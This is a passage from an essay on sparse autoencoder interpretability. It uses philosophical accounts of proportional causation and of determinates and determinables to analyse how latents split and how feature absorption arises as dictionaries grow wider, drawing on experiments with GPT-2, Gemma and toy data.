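This is a good reason not to regard splitting as a failure in itself. But the comparison with biology is loose. Ion channels are working parts of a neuron, whereas the algebra latent just covers, in more detail, some of the tokens that the broad mathematical latent covers. We therefore can't use an account of how mechanisms nest inside one another to decide which of two overlapping latents to cite. Williams and colleagues say researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard is stricter than general usefulness, but how to apply it to a particular pair of latents remains open.

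Woodward's account supports the second claim. Someone interested in grammar will ask why the model produced a noun, and someone interested in its knowledge of mathematics will ask why it produced "quotient". Their interests lead them to different questions, so they rightly cite different latents. But if both ask about the noun and one cites the algebra latent, that person has given the worse explanation, whatever their interests are. Whether the subject matter changes the chance of a noun, once the broad latent is on, is a fact about the model. If the model followed "the" with nouns in algebra and verbs in machine learning, the broad latent would be the wrong one to cite for the noun, regardless of anyone's purposes.

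The two claims are therefore compatible, as long as the behaviour to be explained is specified fully enough. A researcher has to specify the contrast, the feature of the output, the range of texts and how much leftover variation is tolerable. These choices all depend partly on the researcher's purpose. For example, someone who needs to predict the chance of a noun to within one percentage point would reject a broad latent that someone else finds good enough. Once these choices are made, the right grain is an empirical question, and it could turn out that no coarse description works. Physics is possible because microscopic details often don't matter. Woodward cites the physicists Goldenfeld and Kadanoff, who note that if they always did, modelling a bulldozer would mean modelling its quarks. Whether the details of a language model's features can be ignored in the same way may vary from one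 behaviour to another.

### Explanations as messages to a listener

In a third reading of the pigeon case, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, treat an explanation as a message and measure how good it is by how much it improves the listener's later decisions. They agree with Woodward that "because" has to introduce a genuine cause, but they try to derive proportionality from how people interpret one another instead of adding it as a separate rule.

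In their version, Alice and Bob see a pigeon peck at a scarlet target. Bob wants to buy targets for a demonstration. He doesn't know whether the bird would also peck at crimson or at blue, so there are four possibilities: scarlet only, scarlet and crimson, scarlet and blue, or all three. He gets a payoff of 1 if he buys exactly the right colours and 0 otherwise. The bird in fact pecks at scarlet and crimson. Alice knows this and can tell Bob that the bird pecked because the target was scarlet, red, "scarlet or blue", or coloured.

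Suppose Bob initially thinks the four possibilities are equally likely. With no explanation he can only guess, and his expected payoff is 1/4. Taken literally, "because it was red" rules out two of the four, since the bird must peck at both reds, and raises the payoff to 1/2. Bob can also reason that if the bird pecked at all three colours, Alice would have said "coloured". This leaves only the possibility that it pecks at just scarlet and crimson, so his payoff is 1. If Alice says "scarlet", he will infer that the bird pecks only at scarlet, because otherwise she would have chosen another word. He then buys the wrong targets and gets nothing. By this measure, the overly specific explanation is worse than no explanation, even though it is true.

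The inference depends on the words available to the speaker. Harding and colleagues point out that "scarlet or blue" is cumbersome. If Alice would avoid the phrase for that reason even when it was accurate, Bob can no longer infer from her saying "scarlet" that the bird ignores blue.

Harding and colleagues don't discuss what this implies for dictionaries. A researcher who explains a model's behaviour with latents can only use the labels in the dictionary. If a nested dictionary has both a broad mathematical latent and an algebra latent, and the researcher cites the algebra latent to explain a noun, a reader may reasonably infer that the specific subject mattered. If the dictionary has only narrow latents, the reader shouldn't infer this, because the researcher had no broader label to use. A reader who doesn't know what the dictionary contains can't tell these cases apart. So a dictionary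 without broad latents makes it harder for the researcher to say that the details don't matter, even when the researcher knows they don't.

Unlike Woodward, Harding and colleagues make the right grain depend on the listener. The same question about the same bird can have different best answers for listeners who know different things or face different choices. For an engineer who will only use the model on algebra texts, the algebra latent explains the noun as well as the broad one does. Woodward could reply that the engineer has narrowed the range of texts and so is asking a different question. That reply covers many such cases, but not those where listeners differ in what they already know or find easy to understand. These seem to be differences in how to present an explanation, and they don't alter which latents the model's behaviour depends on.

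Often nobody knows what decision the listener faces. In such cases, Harding and colleagues substitute a game in which the listener picks one variable to change and is scored by how often this changes the fact being explained. The game is close to the first test averaged over situations, and to what researchers do when they steer a model by choosing a latent to adjust.

### Whether the finest latent always explains more

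The main objection to this view is that it overrates coarse latents. An active algebra latent is enough to predict that a noun is likely, and it also carries information about the subject matter, which the broad latent lacks. Franklin-Hall makes the general form of this objection to Woodward, arguing that lower-level explanations represent more of the features on which an outcome depends, so by Woodward's own standard they should always be preferred.

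Part of the answer is that the narrower latent gives more information about this token but less about what the noun depends on. Someone who knows only that the algebra latent was active and that a noun followed knows more about the text than someone who cites the broad latent, but can't say whether a noun would have followed in a machine learning text.

A stronger version of the objection includes all the narrow latents in the explanation, not just one, along with the chance of a noun after each. Blanchard considers a similar explanation for Sophie, using a variable with a separate value for every shade and a rule that assigns a peck to each shade of red. Such an explanation omits nothing and implies nothing false. Woodward concedes that it captures the dependence as well as "red" does. He thinks proportionality permits the coarse explanation without requiring it, and that this is enough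 to justify using it. Blanchard isn't entirely convinced, and is inclined to think "red" is still better because it draws only distinctions that affect the pecking.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), a framework for judging interpretability work, treats accuracy and simplicity as separate virtues. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the observed data, and one measure of simplicity is the explanation's length. Listing every mathematical "the" latent makes the account of the noun much longer while hardly raising the probability of what the model did. The extra length greatly improves accuracy when the aim is to explain why the model predicted "quotient" rather than "dataset". In this framework, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit improves the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. The long account of the noun fails this standard,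 because merging entries with nearly equal probabilities would improve its score.

The long account may also be impossible to give. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred latents in one dictionary that mainly respond to "the", and even a very large dictionary can lack latents for some of the subjects a model knows. Woodward counts only explanations that someone can actually set out, not those that exist only in principle. Zhang adds that one must be able to specify any lower-level replacement independently of the outcome it explains. A researcher who collects the latents that make nouns likely, and then cites them to explain why a noun was likely, has only described the outcome again. The researcher has to select the latents some other way, such as by their response to "the" in mathematical text, and that selection relies on the broad property again.

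The objection succeeds if the one thing to be explained is the model's entire set of next-token probabilities. Almost any difference between narrow latents then matters, because each one shifts the chance of some word, so no broad latent can screen off the narrow ones. Zhang answers that a real difference between two distributions may still be irrelevant to a given question, and this is right for a question about nouns and verbs. But researchers who grade a dictionary by how well the model predicts text from its reconstructions are asking about all the probabilities at once. Finer latents usually do help for that purpose, but this does not show that they also give the better explanation of a noun.

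## Whether a split feature is a determinate of the original

The tests for choosing between latents work whether or not a narrow latent is a determinate of a broad one, as scarlet is of red, because Yablo's principle also covers conjunctions. The difference still affects what a researcher can do with a narrow latent. A painter can change the shape of a red, round patch without changing its colour. Scarlet doesn't divide into red and a second property that can be changed separately, because a patch that stops being scarlet is either another shade of red or not red at all. If the narrow latents in a wide dictionary detect conjunctions, a shorter dictionary could list the conjuncts separately and a researcher could study each one alone, which isn't possible if they detect determinates.

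### The marks of determination

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features that philosophers commonly ascribe to determination. Researchers could test latents for six of them:

1. Whatever has the determinate has the determinable. Everything scarlet is red.
2. Determinates at the same level exclude one another. Nothing is scarlet all over and crimson all over.
3. Whatever has the determinable has some determinate of it. Everything red is some shade of red.
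4. Determinates at the same level are comparable in respect of the determinable. As colours, red and orange are more alike than red and blue.
5. The determinate is not the determinable plus an independent property.
6. The determinable is not a mere disjunction, as "red or round" is.

Philosophers dispute several of these marks. David Armstrong objected to exclusion by pointing out that a sauce can be both sweet and sour. An imagined speckled hen may have spots without having any particular number of them, which is a problem for the third mark. Comparability is disputed because it is unclear whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or to a hexagon. Some philosophers reject the last mark because they think a determinable just is the disjunction of its determinates. The encyclopedia allows that some marks may be typical of determination without being required for it, so failing one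 of them doesn't settle whether something is a determinate.

The ban on independent additions matters most here, because it separates determination from the relation of genus to species. On the standard account, a species is a genus plus a further property that sets it apart. Leibniz observed that one could equally treat the further property as the genus. This suggests checking whether a narrow property has a second parent unrelated to the first.

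In 2006 the philosopher Eric Funkhouser proposed a more exact model. A determinable has *determination dimensions*, the respects in which its instances can differ as instances of it. For colour, these are hue, saturation and brightness, which Johnson had said "could not be manifested in separation". The dimensions are the axes of a space in which red is a region, scarlet is a smaller region inside it, and a fully specific shade is a point. One property determines another if both have the same dimensions, the first occupies a proper part of the second's region, and the first keeps whatever cannot vary in the second (such as having three sides, for triangles). "Red and round" does not determine "red", because it also needs the dimensions of shape. "Dark red" does, even though many dark things aren't red, because brightness is already a dimension of colour.

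The philosopher Jessica Wilson sets a stricter condition based on causal powers. A determinable has some but not all of its determinate's powers, and the remaining powers must not be exactly those of another property. Applying this to latents means subtracting the broad latent's effects on the output from the narrow latent's. If the remainder is exactly the effect of some other feature, the narrow latent detects a conjunction. This condition seems to make dark red a conjunction of red and dark, so it may be too strict.

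### How researchers detect and measure splits

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, used *k-sparse probing* to look for splits. They labelled tokens by first letter and trained a linear probe on an SAE's latents, with a penalty that drives most of the probe's weights to zero. They then trained a new probe on only the k latents with the largest weights and scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that start with the letter) and recall (the share of tokens starting with the letter that the probe flags). They counted a split if going from k to k + 1 latents raised F1 by more than 0.03.

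In one Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, the score for L jumped when the probe used a second latent, while the score for N hardly changed. One of the two L latents fires on tokens that start with lower-case l, and the other on tokens that start with upper-case L. Such splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

The method can miss a very fine split. Suppose a letter has n latents that never fire wrongly and that each cover an equal share of its tokens. The probe's F1 with k of them is then 2k/(n + k). With two latents, F1 rises from 0.67 to 1 when the second is added. With a hundred, it rises only from 0.020 to 0.039. That rise is below the threshold, so the method would record no split. A jump in F1 also doesn't show how the latents are related, because the second might add cases that the first misses or correct its false alarms. The parent here is a label that the researcher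 chose. Chanin and colleagues found both L latents in the same dictionary, without starting from a single L latent in a narrower one.

To compare latents across dictionaries, researchers mostly use the cosine similarity of decoder directions or the overlap of activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that these measures can disagree completely, even when both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction but never fire together, as two slices of one broad latent would, or they can always fire together in fixed proportion but have perpendicular directions. A high decoder cosine therefore doesn't show that one latent fires only in cases where the other does.

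Suvorikova and colleagues measure the similarity of two latents' activations, h and g, as

ρ = E[hg] / √(E[h²] E[g²])

where E is the average over tokens. They call E[h²] the latent's energy. In an ideal split, the children have the parent's direction, and whenever the parent fires, exactly one child fires with the same strength. If a child has a share s of the parent's energy, E[hg] is s times the parent's energy, and the formula gives ρ = √s. A child with a quarter of the energy therefore has a similarity of only 0.5, and each of seven equal children has 0.38. Any fixed cut-off on this measure will discard small children, however well they fit. The squares are more useful, since they add up to 1 when mutually exclusive children cover the whole parent. A lower total means that the children leave part of the parent's activity unaccounted for.

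In practice, the directions differ too. In the invented base64 example, the letter and digit latents each have a decoder cosine of 0.8 with the shared base64 direction, but only 0.28 with each other, and they never fire together. Suvorikova and colleagues also define a causal similarity, which compares the changes in output from removing each latent. If the rest of the model responds linearly, causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, so siblings that never fire together score zero even if both change the output in the same way. Decoder cosine is therefore a better guide to whether siblings are comparable.

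They compare whole dictionaries using optimal transport, which finds the lowest-cost way to rearrange one distribution into another. Each latent has a mass equal to its share of its dictionary's energy, and moving a unit of mass from one latent to another costs 2(1 − ρ). In an ideal split considered on its own, the parent's mass divides among its children in proportion to their energy. A child with a quarter of the energy gets a quarter of the mass, at a cost of 1 per unit. The maximum is 2 per unit, so even a perfect split can have a high cost, and the fractions of mass that go to each child are more informative than the cost.

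Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs with 64 latents, trained from different seeds on a very small model of children's stories. Two latents from different SAEs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 99% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's mass. One would expect such an imbalance between a child and its parent, but these two SAEs had the same width. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that the fractions don't establish that two latents mean the same thing or affect the model's output equally.

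*Partition* is a better word than determination for what such measures capture. The set-based definition in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* makes this clear. A broad unit θ splits into θ₁, …, θᵣ when

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, and θᵢ ∩ θⱼ ≈ ∅ for different i and j

where each θ is the set of inputs that activate a unit. This covers the first three marks: each child implies the parent, the children exclude one another, and every case of the parent is a case of some child. It doesn't require the children to be comparable, and it allows independent additions. It also treats the parent as no more than the union of its children, which is the view that the sixth mark rules out. Shades of red satisfy the definition, but so would red things sorted by the country that made them.

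### Why conjunctions look like splits

Suppose every input is a figure with one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, three for colours and three for shapes, needs two active latents to describe each figure. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one. If the model adds a colour direction to a shape direction, both dictionaries can reconstruct every figure perfectly.

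As Till argued, training favours the nine combination latents because one latent for a combination incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two latents for its parts. Jin and colleagues proved that the TopK rule also favours merging the parts into one latent, since merging frees one of the k places for something else. Cao and colleagues found that merging can lower L0 at equal reconstruction, and conclude that this prevents an SAE from learning a unique set of atomic features.

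Suppose a researcher widens the dictionary from six latents to nine, and latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles replace the blue latent. Exactly one of them fires on each blue figure, and none fires on anything else, so blue has split perfectly by the set-based definition. But the square latent has also split perfectly, into blue, red and green squares. The blue-square latent is therefore as much a child of square as of blue, as Leibniz's observation would lead us to expect of a conjunction. Blue squares and blue circles also don't differ in colour, so they are not different ways of being blue.

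The combinations need more latents as the number of values grows. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if the dictionary lists them separately, and 100 if it lists the combinations. A small dictionary has room only for the separate colours and shapes, while a large one has room for the combinations. This difference alone would produce the familiar sequence from broad latents to narrow ones, even if the model had no narrow features. A model may still have a feature for blue squares, but a latent for them would be likely to appear in a wide dictionary whether or not it does.

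### Splits without a hierarchy

A conjunction has real parts, but an SAE can also split a feature that has no finer kinds and doesn't combine with other features. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* showed this with artificial data drawn in equal proportion from two round clouds of points, where the ideal dictionary would seem to have one latent for each cloud. Shi and colleagues report that the clouds were in 100 dimensions, and that a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary with two for every penalty weight up to about 7. Collecting more data would not change the result, because the construction doesn't depend on the sample. Each cloud contains only random scatter, so the extra latents can't be tracking subtypes.

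The same paper found a similar split in GPT-2 Small, on the task of choosing the right one of two names. The feature that split was which name came first, a property with just two values. SAEs trained on the task spread it over ten or more latents, which fired on small groups of sentences that hardly overlapped and had no obvious common meaning. Yet a hand-built dictionary with one vector for each value worked well. When the researchers swapped one vector for the other, the model's prediction matched the intended one more than 80% of the time.

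These slices were more alike across seeds and training sets than chance would explain, so they are not just noise from one training run. They may follow some pattern that nobody has identified, but they can't be determinates of coming first, because there are no different ways of coming first. The dimensions in Funkhouser's model have to come from the property, not from the activation space in which the network encodes it. If we took them from the activation space, any slice of a cloud of activations could count as a determinate, since it is a region inside a larger region.

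The training objective also makes two of the marks hard to use as evidence. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another latent is active. Splitting a parent into mutually exclusive children is one way to meet this condition. The paper checked 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents in an ordinary SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations on the type of text used in training. We should therefore expect siblings to exclude one another whatever the model's own features are like. A single ordinary dictionary is also unlikely to show the implication from child to parent, so we should look for it between a narrow dictionary and a wide one.

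The same paper also has an example where inclusion is an accident of the sampled text. On French Wikipedia, the GPT-2 SAE's latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time its latent for words like "as" did. On the training text, the "as" latent sometimes fired without the loan-word latent, so the pair doesn't meet Yablo's condition.

*A Geometric View* found that inclusion between latents can appear where labels have no hierarchy and be missing where they do. On artificial clusters whose labels had no hierarchy, the regions that SAEs learned for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, compared with 70–73% the other way round. This looks like a hierarchy but comes only from the geometry. Labels that do nest, such as "starts with st" and "starts with s", rarely had nested latents. The researchers matched each label to the smallest latent that fired on 70% of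 its tokens, in 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Most of the child label's tokens still activated the parent's latent, but the child's latent lay inside the parent's in only 0.8% of 58,104 nested label pairs. Tokens that start with "tw", for example, ended up under a latent for w instead of one for t.

### Verdicts on the examples

The table therefore applies the marks to the properties the latents seem to detect, not to the exact inputs on which they fire. It leaves out the mark about disjunctions, which concerns only the parent.

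| Split | Implies the parent | Siblings exclude each other | Siblings cover the parent | Comparable in that respect | Adds nothing independent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper-case and lower-case L | Yes | Yes | Yes | Barely, with only two | Disputable | Close to determinates |
| Days of the week | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Determinates |
| Opposite halves of one variable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Determinates |
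| Base64 letters, digits and encoded ASCII | Yes | Only letters and digits | Nearly | No | No | Conjunctions |
| Blue squares, circles and triangles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Conjunctions |
| "Short" and other words that start with S | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Species of a genus |
| Slices of "came first" | Yes | Mostly | Unknown | No | Unclear | Partition |

Whether upper-case L is a determinate of L depends on which account of determination we accept. Case is independent of L in the sense that other letters can be upper-case too, but nothing can be upper-case without being some letter, just as nothing can be dark without having some colour. If the parent property is "starts with L, as written", case is one of the dimensions in which written letters vary, and upper-case L is a determinate on Funkhouser's model. On Wilson's condition, upper-case L is a conjunction of being L and being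 upper-case, rather than a determinate, if being upper-case has its own effects on the model's output across all letters. That seems likely, since capitals often mark names and the starts of sentences.

Base64 digits are further from being determinates. Digits occur in plenty of text that isn't base64, so "digit" is a second parent. The only clear difference between the effects of the digit and letter latents is that the digit latent makes further digits less likely, and this comes from how the tokenizer joins digits in any text. By Wilson's condition, this suggests a conjunction of "base64" and "digit". Encoded ASCII classifies a string by what it encodes rather than by its characters, so it isn't a sibling of the other two. The token ICAgICAg, for example, is all letters and encodes six ASCII spaces, so the properties overlap even if the three latents never fire on the same token. Letters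 and digits also leave out the few other symbols that base64 uses.

The word "short" has to start with S, so the "short" feature implies its parent. But "short" and "snake" start with S in exactly the same way and differ in their other letters and meaning, so being the word "short" is not a way of starting with S. The "short" feature fits the traditional model of a species, where the first letter is the genus and the rest of the word distinguishes it from others in that genus. The latents for "the" in algebra and "the" in machine learning are more clearly conjunctions, as is the Einstein latent if its meta-latents are real parts.

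Of the familiar examples, days of the week best fit the idea that split features are determinates of the original. In GPT-2 Small, a dictionary with 768 latents has a single weekday latent, while one with 49,152 has separate latents for Monday, Tuesday and so on, along with some that cover several days. Shi and colleagues cite work that found the days arranged in a circle within a two-dimensional part of a model's activations. Position on the circle is a natural determination dimension, so the days can be compared by how close they are, and Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. The individual days don't cover every case, since the word "weekday" names no particular day.

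The circle also makes it unclear whether the latents are alternatives, with one for each day, or components that mix to represent the days, as red, green and blue light mix to make the colours on a screen. Non-negative combinations of three directions 120 degrees apart can reach every point in a plane, so three latents would be enough to encode all seven days as mixtures. Each of these latents would measure one component of a day rather than detect a determinate. Measuring how often the latents fire on the same token would distinguish the two cases, since alternatives should rarely fire together and components often would.

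The sparsity penalty would produce latents for single days whether or not the model treats the days as separate categories. On a circle of radius 1, encoding a day midway between two of the corners takes both corner latents at strength 1, for a total of 2, while encoding it with its own latent takes a total of only 1. So although the one-day latents look like alternatives, they don't show that the model treats the days that way. The days count as determinates because of their positions on the circle, however a dictionary encodes them.

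It is less clear whether the weekday latent tracks anything the days have in common. Its direction seems close to the average of the seven day directions, but this doesn't show that the days share a feature, because even seven perpendicular directions have an average, with a cosine of 0.38 to each. A better test of the sixth mark would be to train a weekday probe on five of the days and see whether it detects the other two.

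The opposite halves of a variable satisfy the marks of a determinate even more clearly, but this doesn't show that the model itself divides the variable that way. Some SAEs for Gemma 2 have pairs of latents with opposite decoder directions, each active on 10% to 50% of tokens. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* explains these pairs with a simple case where the data vary along one line. The best dictionary then has at most two latents, and it has two if the variable is above its minimum more than half the time. Each latent covers the values on one side of a central point. These ranges are as much determinates of the variable as warm and cold are of temperature. But the pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative activations, so the division comes from the SAE and not from the model.

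The examples that qualify, or nearly do, are those where the parent property has its own range of variation, such as a position in the week, a value on a line or the case of a letter. Nobody has counted how many of the splits in a large dictionary are like this. A researcher could count them by taking the part of each narrow latent's direction that its parent lacks and checking whether that part also appears in text that contains nothing of the parent's kind. It presumably would for base64 digits, because ordinary text is full of digits, but it should not for Monday if only its place on the circle distinguishes it from the other days.

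## Whether the coarse feature survives when finer ones are added

If a dictionary has one latent for red and another for scarlet, a scarlet patch should activate both, because everything scarlet is red. In SAEs, however, the narrow latent often fires alone in such cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption, because the narrow latent has absorbed the direction that the broad one would otherwise supply. The broad latent remains in the dictionary and still seems to stand for red, but it no longer fires on some red things.

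This makes absorption harder to notice than a complete split. A researcher who finds seven latents for single days and none for weekdays in general knows that the broad latent has gone. After absorption, the broad latent remains, and the texts on which it fires most strongly still fit its label. Someone has to check the cases where it should have fired to find its failures. In the later paper *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues imagine a latent for American cities that doesn't fire on New York or Detroit because more specific latents fire instead.

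### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a parent feature and a child feature are represented by perpendicular unit vectors. The parent occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with the child on 5%, and the child never occurs alone. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these inputs perfectly in two ways.

| Arrangement | Parent alone (20% of inputs) | Parent and child (5%) | L0 | Average sum of activations |
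|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | Parent latent at 1 | Both latents at 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absorption | Parent latent at 1 | Child latent at √2 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

In the first arrangement, each latent points along one feature's direction. In the second, the child latent points along the sum of the two directions, so it can reconstruct an input with both features by itself. The sum has length √2, or about 1.41, so the activations average 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27. This makes the penalty only about 10% smaller than in the first arrangement, but since the reconstruction error is zero in both, absorption has the lower loss for any sparsity penalty (ignoring the slight shrinkage of activations, as before).

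The same incentive applied to the base64 letters and digits discussed earlier. The two narrow latents covered every case between them, so the best arrangement had no general base64 latent. Here the parent often occurs without the child, so the SAE still needs a latent, but only for the parent without the child.

Training can also get from separate latents to absorption by small steps. Let the child latent take over a fraction δ of the parent's direction, while the parent latent fires correspondingly less when both features are present. With decoder directions of length one, the activations then average

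0.20 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

The average falls steadily from 0.30 at δ = 0 to 0.28 at δ = 0.5 and 0.27 at δ = 1, while the reconstruction stays perfect. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the decoder directions can be any length. In that version the average falls from 0.30 to 0.25, which makes the saving look larger. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof only compares arrangements within this one family, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

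Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on data of this kind, using four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then let one of the rarer features, the child, occur only when the common one did, without changing how often it occurred. The common feature's latent kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder gained a negative component along the child's direction, which switched the latent off whenever the child was present. The child latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so it must have caused the absorption.

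The switch-off was complete because both features always had strength 1. When the parent's strength varied, the parent latent still fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. The child latent supplies a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78 by these figures, and the parent latent supplies the rest. When the parent's strength was only 0.75, the parent latent was off. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption.

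Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy either. In another variation, the parent was absent in 5% of the child's occurrences, and the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. Partial absorption therefore doesn't prove that one feature implies the other. Absorption also doesn't depend on penalising the sum of activations, since it occurred in an SAE that instead kept only the largest activations in each batch.

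### The word "short"

The best evidence from a language model comes from a spelling task. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that listed a few words with their first letters, then a new word whose first letter the model had to supply. They applied a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents to the activations at the new word. In layer 3, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe for the letter S classifies it correctly.

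Another latent, 1085, does fire on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 normally would.

To test whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers ablated the latents one at a time and measured the margin between the correct letter's score and the average score of the other letters. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE would not itself change the model's output. Ablating latent 1085 reduced the margin by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than 0.5.

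Latent 1085 presumably also carries the word's meaning, so this result alone doesn't show which part of the latent matters. The researchers removed the probe's S direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeated the ablation, which then had no significant effect. So the model relies on the S direction when it spells "short", and in this dictionary that direction comes from a latent that a researcher would label "the word *short*".

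### Measuring absorption

To estimate how common this is, Chanin and colleagues find the latent that best detects each letter, or several latents if the letter has split into something like upper and lower case. They then collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are inactive. For each such token, they estimate the effect of ablating each active latent. They count the token as a case of absorption if the largest effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0 and the direction of the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly.

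Chanin and colleagues' test is stricter than some definitions of absorption because it requires a substitute latent that affects the output. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* defines absorption as any case in which the parent latent fails to fire on part of the child concept. That definition would include ordinary misses, such as those of a latent whose threshold is too high, even if no other latent had taken over its direction.

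They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested. These included the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at many levels of sparsity, and SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones. Shi and colleagues report that average rates reached about 0.35. The rates showed no clear pattern across layers but varied a lot from letter to letter.

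Shi and colleagues report a similar effect of width in SAEBench, a benchmark that covers more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Widening the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every design but worsened absorption for every design except Matryoshka SAEs.

Adjusting the sparsity doesn't solve the problem. In the first-letter tests, letter latents in SAEs with few active latents tended to give few false alarms but miss many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they tended to miss fewer words but give more false alarms. The best compromise was an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B's layers and roughly 50 to 100 in the second half. The best setting also differed by letter, and no SAE detected first letters as well as the probe.

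These rates are rough. Chanin and colleagues think they are probably too low, because the test ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. The test also can't detect absorption in the later layers, because by about layer 18 the model has already copied the letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how often the test finds absorption where there is none. All the evidence from trained models comes from spelling, which is convenient to test because every word has a known first letter. We don't know whether a latent for legal language or for deception has as many gaps. The rates may not carry over to other models either, since Jin and colleagues found almost no absorption in an ordinary SAE for Qwen3-8B.

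### Why hierarchies are unstable

The arithmetic above compares two particular arrangements. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves more generally that an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only while another is active. The proof uses a condition on what one latent does while the other is off.

For two latents A and B, we subtract B's average activation from its activations, then rescale the result so that its lowest value across all inputs is −1. In an optimal dictionary, the negative of the cosine similarity between the two decoder directions must lie between the lowest and highest of these rescaled values on inputs where A is off.

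Separate latents for a parent and child fail this condition. Let A be a latent for dogs and B a latent for labradors. When A is off, there is no dog and therefore no labrador, so B is always at −1. To meet the condition, the cosine similarity would have to be exactly 1, so the two latents would point in the same direction and be one latent.

Absorption gets around this. In the example with frequencies of 25% and 5%, the parent latent is off whenever the child latent is on, so when the parent is off, the child's rescaled activation ranges from −1 to 19. The two directions now have a cosine similarity of 0.71, and −0.71 falls inside that range, so the condition holds. It also holds with the roles reversed, where the range is −1 to 4.

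A complete split also passes. The paper treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the narrow categories is "none of the others". On this account, as a dictionary grows, a broad latent comes to represent only the cases that the narrower latents don't yet cover. This fits the finding that absorption increases with dictionary width, and it would explain why some broad latents seem to persist in large dictionaries while others disappear.

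*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It considers parent concepts that are present exactly when at least one of their sub-concepts is, as red is present exactly when some shade of red is. For such concepts, it proves that absorption can occur at *partial minima*, which are points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone can't lower the loss. In its example, one latent fires only on Border Collies, while another fires on the other three breeds. Training may get stuck at such a point even if a better solution exists.

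These results describe where the loss is low, but training may not end up there. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. In some settings, every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. No SAE recovered all the features. None contained a latent that merged two features, which is what the child latent does in absorption. The SAEs reconstructed the data almost perfectly by using about 75 to 125 latents on an average input that contained only four to eight features. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference in the one setting where Plascencia tried it. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no full recoveries and no merges.

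This conflicts less than it might seem with the toy experiment of Chanin and colleagues, which used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, nearly the easiest version of the problem. Plascencia's features outnumbered the dimensions four to one, so their directions overlapped, and the SAEs were basic ones without later improvements. An SAE that hasn't found the features can't absorb one into another. Still, Plascencia's result is a reason not to infer from theory alone that a trained dictionary contains absorbed latents. For language models, the experiment on "short" found an absorbed latent directly, so the inference isn't needed.

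### When the parent takes over the children

*HiPACE* gives a formula for when absorption is advantageous, but it uses the word differently. It means that several children collapse into a single latent for their parent, so the broad latent survives and the narrow ones disappear.

The analysis assumes that each child's direction is the sum of the parent's direction, which has length one, and a perpendicular part of its own, which has length α. Different children's perpendicular parts are also perpendicular to one another. If k children are present, the activation is k times the parent's direction plus the k perpendicular parts. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ for each active latent, regardless of how strongly it fires.

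Using one latent for each child gives a perfect reconstruction at a price of λk. Using a single parent latent costs only λ but loses all the separate parts, which adds an error of α²k. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k / (k − 1)

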